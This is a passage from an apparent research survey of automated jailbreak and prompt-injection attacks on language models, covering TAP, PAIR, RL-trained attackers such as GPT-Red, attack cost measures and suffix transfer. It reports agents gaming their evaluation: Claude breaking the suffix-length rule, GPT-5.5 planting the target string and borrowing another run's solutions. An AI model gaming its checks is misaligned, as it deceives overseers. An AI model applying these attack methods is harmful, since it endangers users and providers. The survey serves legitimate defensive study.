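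*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In each round of the method, called TAP, the attacker writes several variations of each prompt kept from the previous round. A second model, the evaluator, removes the variations that seem unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers, and the prompts with the highest scores go through to the next round.

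Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part of TAP at a time and found that branching accounts for most of its success, while pruning mainly reduces the number of queries. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 48% without branching, when it tried only one variation per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Against the original GPT-4, TAP reached 90% with about 29 queries per request, while PAIR reached 60% with about 38. The companies have long since replaced all these models, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

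### The ability of the attacker and the target

In PAIR and TAP the attacker is a language model, so the same algorithm can be weak or strong depending on which model is used. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives some evidence of how much the choice of model matters. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim and the planted request may be harmless in itself, but the same search methods apply. Prompt injection is also easier to score, because the test environment checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, so no judge has to interpret a reply.

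On Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable progress within a reasonable computing budget. However, GPT-5, a frontier model, wrote all of TAP's attacks in this comparison, while GCG had no attacker model. The gap therefore reflects the attacker's ability as well as the search method.

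When the researchers varied the attacker model, more capable models wrote more effective injections. However, some attackers refused to write adversarial prompts because of their safety training. An evaluator who uses such an attacker may therefore mistake its refusals for robustness in the target, as may have happened with Gemini in the *ADVERSA* tests.

The target matters at least as much. TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time when GPT-5 attacked GPT-5. GPT-5 is more capable than Qwen3-4B and has also had far more safety training, so comparing them as targets can't separate the effects of capability and safety training. That would require targets that differ in capability but not in safety training, which developers rarely produce.

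More recent attackers plan and run the whole loop themselves. *Claudini* counts *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, among these descendants of PAIR and TAP. The security company Dreadnode has built a similar tool. A person describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks and writes the report. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dreadnode researchers Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) report using it on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with a success rate of about 85% and no code written by a person.

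That rate is weak evidence of the agent's skill, because the agent relied on TAP, which had already exceeded 80% against several models. The agent's advantage is that it saves labor. Dheekonda and colleagues say work that took weeks now takes hours, and that someone who has never programmed an attack could run one. They are describing their own product, so an independent timing would be useful.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

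PAIR's attacker carries nothing over from one search to the next. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's weights based on what worked, so it starts the next search with better prompts. The reward is a judge's score of the target's answers to the attacker's prompts.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a common version of this method. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The size and direction of the training push depend on how an attack compares with the rest of its group:

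A_i = (r_i − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its A is nearly 4, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.25. Training then strongly favors the features of that one attack, even incidental ones. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every A is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

This reward depends only on whether an attack succeeds, so an attacker with one reliable trick scores as high as an attacker with fifty. When an attack works, training makes the attacker more likely to sample it again, which brings more rewards for the same attack and makes it likelier still. The attacker stops sampling alternatives, so any that would have worked go untested. The question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 narrowed in this way.

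Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, variety is the average distance between attacks in a numerical representation of their meaning, and style variety excludes differences in topic.

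| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Style variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also given a separate goal and example for each attack | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from its own earlier attacks | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, but rewarded for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Beutel and colleagues restored some of the variety in two ways. They had a language model produce thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success, and rewarded the attacker for staying close to an example written for that goal. They also let the attacker make several successive attempts and rewarded each one for how much it differed from the most similar earlier attempt. The final reward multiplies these terms, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another.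 It also includes a penalty for length, because the attacker had learned that it could easily make its prompts look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

The success rates may be misleading because the general moderation classifier that judged success also supplied part or all of the reward. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether each reply did what its goal required, the attacker rewarded only for success fell from 96% to zero. The attacker with separate goals scored 15%, and the two attackers rewarded for differing from their earlier attempts scored 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to draw out any text that the classifier would flag.

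Attacks lost less variety in Tava's more recent experiment. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a small Phi defender in alternation, rewarding the attacker only for success. After 24 updates, the spread of attacks on any one request had fallen to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's in all three runs. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava took several precautions to keep the attacker from changing too fast, which may be why its attacks didn't become nearly identical like those of OpenAI's success-only attacker. The two studies also measured variety differently.

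In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, in one case to 166% of its starting level, and it stayed below 75% only near the end of training. A developer who checked early would have seen no problem. Tava stopped after looking at interim results and tested only 26 requests, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall decline.

Rewarding variety directly doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an extra reward for it sometimes produced an attacker that was both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs ended with very poor attackers. Among the models trained without this reward, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied.

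Someone who wants one harmful answer needs only one attack that works, but a developer needs to know about all the others too, because a model trained to resist one attack may still be vulnerable to the rest.

### Agents that write the search algorithm

In the methods described so far, people designed the search and a program carried it out. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed the search. The agents wrote new versions of gradient search to find attack prompts, rather than writing the prompts themselves.

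An agent, in most runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of 33 published methods. It proposed a new algorithm, wrote it as a program, submitted it for testing and read the resulting loss. It repeated this cycle about 100 times per run. Every algorithm got the same computing budget and suffix length, so none had the advantage of a longer search.

One pair of runs targeted an open model that OpenAI built to screen messages for safety. The best new algorithm succeeded on 32 of 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen (80%), compared with 19 (48%) for the best earlier method. For each run, *Claudini* reports the version that did best on those same 40 requests, which slightly inflates its score. The 48% is inflated in the same way, because it is the best score among 33 earlier methods. A second, independent run reached 75%.

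The earlier methods had overfitted to the single request used for development. The best of them reached a loss of 0.02 on that request, lower than the new algorithm's 0.13, but its loss on the unseen requests was 0.91, compared with 0.23 for the new algorithm.

Another set of runs used no harmful content. The agents had to make models output random strings of tokens. These strings have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so only the quality of the search could lower the loss. For comparison, the researchers used a standard program to tune the numerical settings of 25 of the earlier methods, with 100 trials for each. On unseen strings, Claude's best algorithm reached a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned method.

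That algorithm also worked on a task it was not designed for. The researchers ran it on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and got the model to output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. They reused the algorithm rather than a finished prompt, so an attacker still needs the new target's weights.

Most of the gains came from combining existing methods. The winning algorithm merged two of the agent's earlier versions, which had themselves combined published techniques. The agent then tried 46 variants that differed only in their numerical settings. The few ideas that seemed new were mostly ways to make progress again after the loss had stopped falling, such as randomly replacing some tokens. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, independently arrived at the same central idea as Claude.

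This explains why the agents did much worse when they were given only GCG instead of the library. Claude's best loss on the development strings rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. With only GCG, an agent has little to combine, no record of which parts work, and a weaker method to start from. Claude partly made up for this by finding another published method online, while GPT-5.5 kept adjusting GCG.

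Even so, Claude's score of 2.12 beat the strongest earlier method at its original settings (3.78), though not the tuned version (1.70). Claude could therefore improve on GCG without the library, but by much less than with it. Each condition seems to have been run only once, and agents have improved since, so the size of the gap may not hold.

The agents also gamed the score. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to exceed the permitted suffix length and to start each search from its previous best answer. This lowered the reported loss but didn't help on unseen requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the required string into the input at the start. This gave it the lowest loss of any agent but didn't improve the search method, and the researchers excluded that version. Separately, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude run was sharing its computers and tried to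 build on Claude's solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Automating this kind of research requires a test that the agent can't see and a person to read what the agent did.

### Search as a defender's tool

Fixed tests overstate a defense's strength because real attackers adapt to the defense. According to *Claudini*, Nasr and colleagues extended this lesson to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Developers have responded by running adaptive attacks on their own models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that the company used to find and patch flaws in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger attacker of this kind, GPT-Red.

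GPT-Red is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI used about as much compute to train it as for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent flagship model, and doesn't release it. In training, GPT-Red competes against defender models. It receives a situation, such as an agent about to read an email, and a goal, such as making the agent leak data. It can test attacks on the defender and see the results before submitting a final one. It earns a reward if the final attack works and follows the rules about what a real attacker could control. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task, so that it can't win by doing nothing.

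GPT-Red had better feedback than most outsiders could get. It received the defender's reply and often also comments from judge models and the probabilities of the reply's tokens.

In early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, the same collapse that Beutel and colleagues had seen. OpenAI then used many defenders with different strengths, including its most robust past models up to GPT-5.5, so that no single trick would work on all of them. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that an early attacker, trained against nine models, had found for each model and replayed them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

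OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of a public prompt injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Part of that lead comes from being able to practice on the target. According to the paper, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attempts first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

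OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are sent in the chat itself. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, the model fails one-sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now works less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no sign that the model became more robust by refusing legitimate requests.

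Only part of the change since GPT-5.1 is due to GPT-Red, because OpenAI was already training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the post. A smaller controlled experiment better isolates the method's effect. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks first, and a model that kept learning. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

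The results are weaker on attacks unlike those in training. For indirect injections, which are hidden in material an agent reads, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and also on kinds of task left out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Some of the apparent failures are grading errors, but failing on even a few percent of planted instructions is too much for an agent that reads thousands of web pages. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the copied contest, less than 4% of its attempts succeeded. None of these tests included the other safeguards around OpenAI's products.

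There is much less evidence about jailbreaks. GPT-Red was trained on them too, with rewards based on how close the reply came to the most harmful possible answer. The rules disqualified attacks that already contained the forbidden content and merely asked the model to translate or rework it, which other judges have wrongly counted as successes. But Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, and nearly all the improvements they report concern prompt injection.

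In the comparison with GPT-5.6, the defender was also trained last. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 and revise its attempts, but it could not learn the new model's weaknesses in training. A harder test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and count the failures again. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers, and says it has continued to find new attacks that break its existing models as it has scaled up this training.

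## What an attack costs, measured on a common scale

OpenAI spent heavily on computing to train GPT-Red, while someone who copies a jailbreak from a website spends almost nothing. Success rates don't reflect this difference, even when every attack gets the same number of queries.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying. Both have an ASR@10 of 100%, though the second took ten times as many attempts. Attacks that use the same number of queries can also require very different amounts of computation, because some do a lot of computing before they send each prompt.

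The chosen limit can also determine which attack looks stronger, as it did in the tests by Feng and colleagues. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks under the same limits. When attacks could send Llama-3.1-8B five queries per request, the tree search TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 queries, TAP succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%.

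### Units of cost

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Exposure to the provider's limits and monitoring | Work done before a prompt is sent |
| Computation | Work by every model the attack uses | Human labor and the risk of being caught |
| Money | The attacker's bill for models and hardware | Unpaid labor, and tools someone else built |
| Time | How long the attacker waits | How many people or machines worked in parallel |
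| Expert labor | Skill and effort | Differences between experts and their tools |

He and colleagues prefer queries as the measure because every black-box attack needs them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them through rate limits and account bans. They count calls to the attacker's own model separately, and no attack that used such a model was the most efficient on both counts. One such attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 queries, but it needed so few because it rewrote each prompt repeatedly before sending it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out message length, prices and the work of writing templates.

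Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build queries into the success rate itself, since each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A success after K extra queries, out of a maximum of N, scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

A success on the first query scores 1, and one that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The weight of 0.2 was chosen rather than derived from a measured risk of detection. The budget also differs between attacks, so 20 queries by the attacker-model search PAIR carry the same maximum penalty as 250 steps of gradient search. PAIR's scores fell by exactly a fifth on all three models tested, which implies that every success was counted as using the full budget. For gradient search, only the steps up to the one that produced its best suffix were counted. The discounted scores therefore can't show which attack uses more resources.

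Timm and colleagues estimate the monetary cost of an attack by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of candidate prompts an attacker tries before finding a universal jailbreak and by the number of attempts spent on each candidate. The number of attempts per candidate matters because showing that a prompt works reliably takes many more attempts than seeing it work once. They estimate that an attacker who skips a quick first test of each candidate pays about 5 to 11 times as much as one who runs it.

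They also raise the estimate when the successful prompts are near-copies of one another, because they count ten versions of one trick as a single weakness. But when an attacker draws at random from a fixed list, the expected wait for a success depends only on how many prompts work, however similar they are. The adjustment makes more sense for an attacker with a different list, which might not contain that trick. All the estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so for anyone else they are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

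Expert time reflects the skill an attack requires, which the other units miss. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. UK Tech News (2025) cites a similar increase, roughly 40-fold, from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These times are for specialists, and a beginner might need far longer or never succeed.

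### Computation as a common scale

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A TFLOP is a trillion of them. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost of this forward pass is approximately

2 × N × L

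A forward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters takes 3.5 TFLOPs for 250 tokens. The backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much compute.

This comparison adds up the compute used in each step of an attack. With ready-made templates, each step runs the target to generate a reply and a judge to read it. A search with an attacker model, here a version of PAIR, also runs that model to write the next prompt. Gradient search (GCG) runs a backward pass and tests more than a hundred candidate suffixes, which together take about 183 TFLOPs per step on a 7-billion-parameter model.

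They then plot risk against compute. For each limit from zero to ten steps, they calculate the share of requests that have succeeded and the average compute per request, counting compute only up to the first success. The compute to 50% risk is the average compute at the lowest limit where at least half of the requests have succeeded. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 HarmBench requests, averaged over ten runs.

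| Attack | Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | Multiple of template cost | ASR after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 399.7 | 17.5 | 73% |
| Attacker model | 38.9 | 1.7 | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 22.8 | 1 | 94% |

Gradient search also used about 10.3 times as much computation as the attacker model. The computation per step implies that gradient search and templates each took an average of about two steps per request to reach 50% risk. They therefore look equal when measured in steps, although gradient search needed 17.5 times as much computation as templates.

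These averages include requests on which the attack failed. *TRACE* (2026) instead calculates the cost per successful jailbreak by dividing the average budget per request by the success rate. At 50% risk, this would be up to twice the figure in the table. To score a defense, *TRACE* divides the cost per success with the defense by the cost without it.

Wang and colleagues compared the computation used by four kinds of attack and found that prompt-rewriting attacks tend to be more efficient than optimization methods such as gradient search.

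### Model size, training and type of harm

Gradient search needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version (399.7 TFLOPs, up from 20.0). Templates needed only 2.8 times as much (22.8 TFLOPs, up from 8.2). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model much better against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little.

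The judge's compute explains much of that contrast. A reply from the smallest model takes at most about 0.3 TFLOPs, so the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, used nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs for templates. The judge uses about the same compute whatever the target's size, which hides most of the increase in the target's own compute. Without the judge, a rough calculation gives an increase of around 30-fold for both attacks, mainly because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters.

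The success rates are better evidence that size matters more for gradient search than for templates. Over the same range of sizes, the ASR after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% for gradient search, but only from 99% to 94% for templates. Size is still a poor guide to a model's resistance, since the average number of rounds to a first success in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) ranged from 1.6 to 55 among eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

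Further training didn't steadily raise the compute an attack needed either. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is available at four stages of its training. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk at each stage, in TFLOPs.

| Stage | Gradient search | Attacker model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
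| After preference optimization | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Fine-tuning made the model hardest to attack, and the two later stages undid part of that gain. After fine-tuning, templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten steps; after the last stage, they succeeded on 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that the final stage's right-or-wrong rewards gave refusals too little weight, but they didn't test either explanation. In experiments by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, however, preference optimization made a Llama model much safer than fine-tuning did.

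Extra reinforcement learning for safety made Qwen3-4B harder to attack with two methods but easier with a third. The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs for the attacker model and from 21.2 to 24.5 for templates. But gradient search, which never reached 50% risk on the ordinary version, did so on the safety-trained one at 189.0 TFLOPs. The researchers attribute this to the training having used attacks in natural language, while gradient search produces strings unlike any of them.

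The computation needed also depended on the type of harm. On the safety-trained model, templates needed about five times as much to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime. The paper also reports that safety training made some categories easier to exploit per unit of computation. Its text and one of its captions list different categories, but both include cybercrime and illegal activities. Wang and colleagues found misinformation easier to elicit than other harms, so which harms are easiest to elicit may depend on the models and attacks.

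### How far the measurements can be trusted

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with up to 8 billion parameters and no outside filters. They also stopped every attack after ten steps, while gradient search normally runs for hundreds (Menon and Cheng ran it for 250).

Gradient search passed 50% risk on Qwen2.5-7B after about two steps, so a longer run wouldn't change the 399.7 TFLOPs figure. Each step changes only one token of the suffix, so many of the successes may be requests that the model would have answered with almost any suffix, or none. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much compute a proper gradient search needs.

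The limit matters more where an attack never reached 50% risk, because a longer search might have reached it. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, 30 of the 40 target models had at least one request that took more than 30 rounds, and the hardest took 926. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a different attack. That attack succeeded on every request to the small model Qwen3-8B within ten attempts per request, but most of its gains on OpenAI's open models came between the tenth and fiftieth attempts.

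The judge can also record false successes. An example in the appendix of *Risk Under Pressure* begins with a request for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the attacker model had changed this into a question about sharing open-source software. The target answered that harmless question, and the judge recorded a success. The judge received only the rewritten prompt, not the original request, so it couldn't detect the change. Such errors would make searches with an attacker model appear to need fewer resources than they do.

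The reported compute figures are not quite consistent either. The paper gives the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By the paper's formula, processing that input would take about 32 TFLOPs, four times the reported total for templates on the smallest model. The ratios between attacks are probably more reliable than the absolute figures, but they would also change if the judge's share is wrong.

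A second benchmark, JailbreakBench, gave almost the same results, with a 19.8-fold rise from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model for gradient search and 2.7-fold for templates. This shows that the results don't depend on the exact set of requests, although the two benchmarks share some. The same judge scored both, so the agreement can't rule out judge errors.

### Spreading the cost of a search

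A search that looks expensive for one request can be cheap for many. Suppose a search costs $300 and finds a prompt that works on 60 requests. The search then costs $5 per request, plus the price of the queries that send the prompt. Accountants call this amortisation. In general, if a search costs S, its result works on n requests and each use costs q, the cost per request is

S/n + q

If the provider blocks the prompt after six requests, the cost of the $300 search rises to $50 per request. A method that can't reuse its results costs $8 for every new request. Ignoring the price of queries, the search is cheaper than this method only if its prompt works on at least 38 requests.

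Reusing prompts helps little with Best-of-N, because a prompt that succeeds once usually fails the next time. Reuse can help much more with gradient search, where Zou and colleagues found that a single suffix can work on many requests.

Ehghaghi and colleagues count a separate search for every request, so their 17.5-fold ratio applies to an attacker who starts afresh each time. If a search using 399.7 TFLOPs produced a suffix that worked on 18 requests, the compute per request would fall below the 22.8 TFLOPs for templates, excluding the compute needed to use the suffix each time. A search of about two steps is unlikely to produce such a suffix, but a longer one might.

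Templates seem to require little computation partly because someone else has already done the work of finding them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero FLOPs, however much work that took. It also argues that such prompts don't last, because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. Timm and colleagues expected the same, so they mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying the prompts word for word. That adaptation is part of the work an attack requires, but a count of computation leaves it out.

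### Whether raising the cost is protection enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers don't need perfect robustness, only enough that an attack takes more effort than it is worth to any realistic attacker. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where experts judge a system by the effort needed to break it.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to an investment first, and the attacker responds by choosing how much effort to make. If the cost of effort is high enough, the attacker does best not to attack. If it is very low, the defender does best to spend only on faster response. In one such case, this cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, both in the model's own units. The paper's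 calculations assume that the attacker weighs costs against gains, and they don't show how high the cost of effort must be to deter attacks on any real model.

The costs measured on small open models are far too low to deter anyone, even though some attacks cost much more than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, running gradient search for up to ten steps on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, and the other two attacks took 30 to 60 minutes. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is at most 10 cents per request for gradient search and 1 cent for the others.

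Developers can make a model harder to attack by training it on attacks, but attackers can respond by using more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied this mainly with classifiers, such as spam detectors. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for training against attacks, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. But larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of defensive training. If that trend continues, an attack could eventually require more computation than the defense.

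*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzed public data on such training and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size. By that estimate, a model ten times larger needs only about four times as much defensive computation. This supports the hopeful reading for developers, but it doesn't measure how fast the attacker's costs grow, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

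A defense that only makes attacks require more computation weakens as computing prices fall. If the price of computation halved every two years, an attack that a developer had made ten times as expensive would cost as much as it did before in under seven years. Better methods also make attacks cheaper. A new attack by He and colleagues succeeded on an average of 81% of requests to five models within 20 queries, compared with 57% for ReNeLLM, and made fewer than half as many calls to the attacker's model as ReNeLLM did.

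Expert labor may also be getting cheaper. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) let four reasoning models attack nine other models without human help, and describe the result as an inexpensive activity open to non-experts. They report a success rate of 97.14% across all combinations of models. That equals 68 of their 70 requests, so the rate may count a request as a success if any combination worked. If so, it would be a poor guide to how often a typical pair of attacker and target succeeds.

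Either attacking models or target models could gain the advantage. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 pairs of models, more capable models are better attackers, but success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. An attacker limited to older models would then face rising costs, while one with access to the newest models might not. Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credits safety gains to engineering investment, so developers can't count on greater capability to keep attack costs high.

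The risk of a banned account or an investigation may deter an attacker who could easily afford the computing, and that risk doesn't fall as computing gets cheaper. Menon and Cheng count queries for this reason, although they leave the effectiveness of real detection systems to later work.

Timm and colleagues warn that attackers could also "shop around", avoiding a high cost by switching models. An attacker who needs one answer only has to break the cheapest model to break that can give it. FAR.AI's cost estimates differ more than a hundredfold between frontier models, so making the best-protected one ten times harder to break may not raise this attacker's cost. Models with downloadable weights make switching easier still. Davies rates them 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and an attacker who runs one privately has no account to lose.

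Switching to a model that is cheaper to attack works only if that model is good enough for the task. A developer therefore gains from making its model expensive to attack if the model can do something that no less protected model can. That gain lasts until a comparable model with weaker safeguards appears. It is smaller for tasks that an attacker can divide, because the more capable model may then need to answer only the harmless parts.

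## Whether a prompt found in one place works in another

When finding a prompt takes a long search, the effort per use is low only if the prompt can be reused. An attacker may want to reuse it for another request to the same model, on another model, on a later version of the same model, or in a product that adds safeguards. Each kind of transfer needs its own test. For example, a suffix that works on most harmful requests to one chatbot may fail on a larger chatbot from the same family.

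*SoK* (2026), a comparison of 13 attacks, measures transfer between models in two ways. The transfer success rate, η, is the rate at which a set of prompts succeeds on the target model. The transfer ratio, η/α, divides that rate by α, the prompts' success rate on the source model, where the attacker made them. The ratio can be high even when the transfer success rate is low. The attack with the highest average ratio, 2.62, had a transfer success rate of only 11.4%. One of its source models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it had succeeded on 2.5% of requests, so even modest success on other models gave a large ratio.

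### From open models to closed ones

The best-known claim that automatically found prompts transfer comes from the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, a gradient-based search method. Its researchers searched for suffixes on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to closed models. The table shows how often the closed models complied.

| Target model | Plain request | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
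|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The highest figures come from letting the attacker try four different suffixes, so they overstate how well any one suffix transfers. The researchers also suspected that suffixes transferred unusually well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so partly imitated the target.

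Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on the same groups of source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They subtracted the success rate of the plain requests to measure only what each suffix added, and they judged success with a classifier instead of refusal matching. They tested on the same requests they had used in the search, which should have favored the suffixes. Even so, the average gain was zero on versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, all trained with preference optimization. The suffixes did transfer to some models without that training. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

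They then searched for suffixes on the preference-trained models. Suffixes found on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work on the other. However, many of these suffixes also failed on the model they were found on, and the average gain on the larger Llama 2 was only 4 percentage points. Such runs mostly measure how hard it is to find a working suffix, and are little evidence of whether a working one would transfer.

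The two papers are compatible. The first showed that some suffixes transfer to some closed models, and Meade and colleagues showed that running the search doesn't reliably produce such a suffix. They say that transferable suffixes for preference-trained models may exist. The journal version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025).

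More recently, Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a low-compute version of the same attack, with at most ten steps of gradient search per request on a source model. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. Success leveled off after the first few steps, so the researchers conclude that more computation would not have helped. But as in their other tests, ten steps are too few to show what a full search could find, and Qwen3-8B might have answered some of these requests without the suffixes.

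The paper identifies the source model for this run as an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model in the description of the experiment, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results section, including a table and a figure. If the results section is right, the source and target models came from the same developer, and the 15% is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

### Why some suffixes work on other requests

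Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between requests on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG on four small open models, 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, with a different random starting point each time. This gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, or 990,000 combinations per model.

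Some requests were vulnerable to many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked across many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was made for and still succeed on others.

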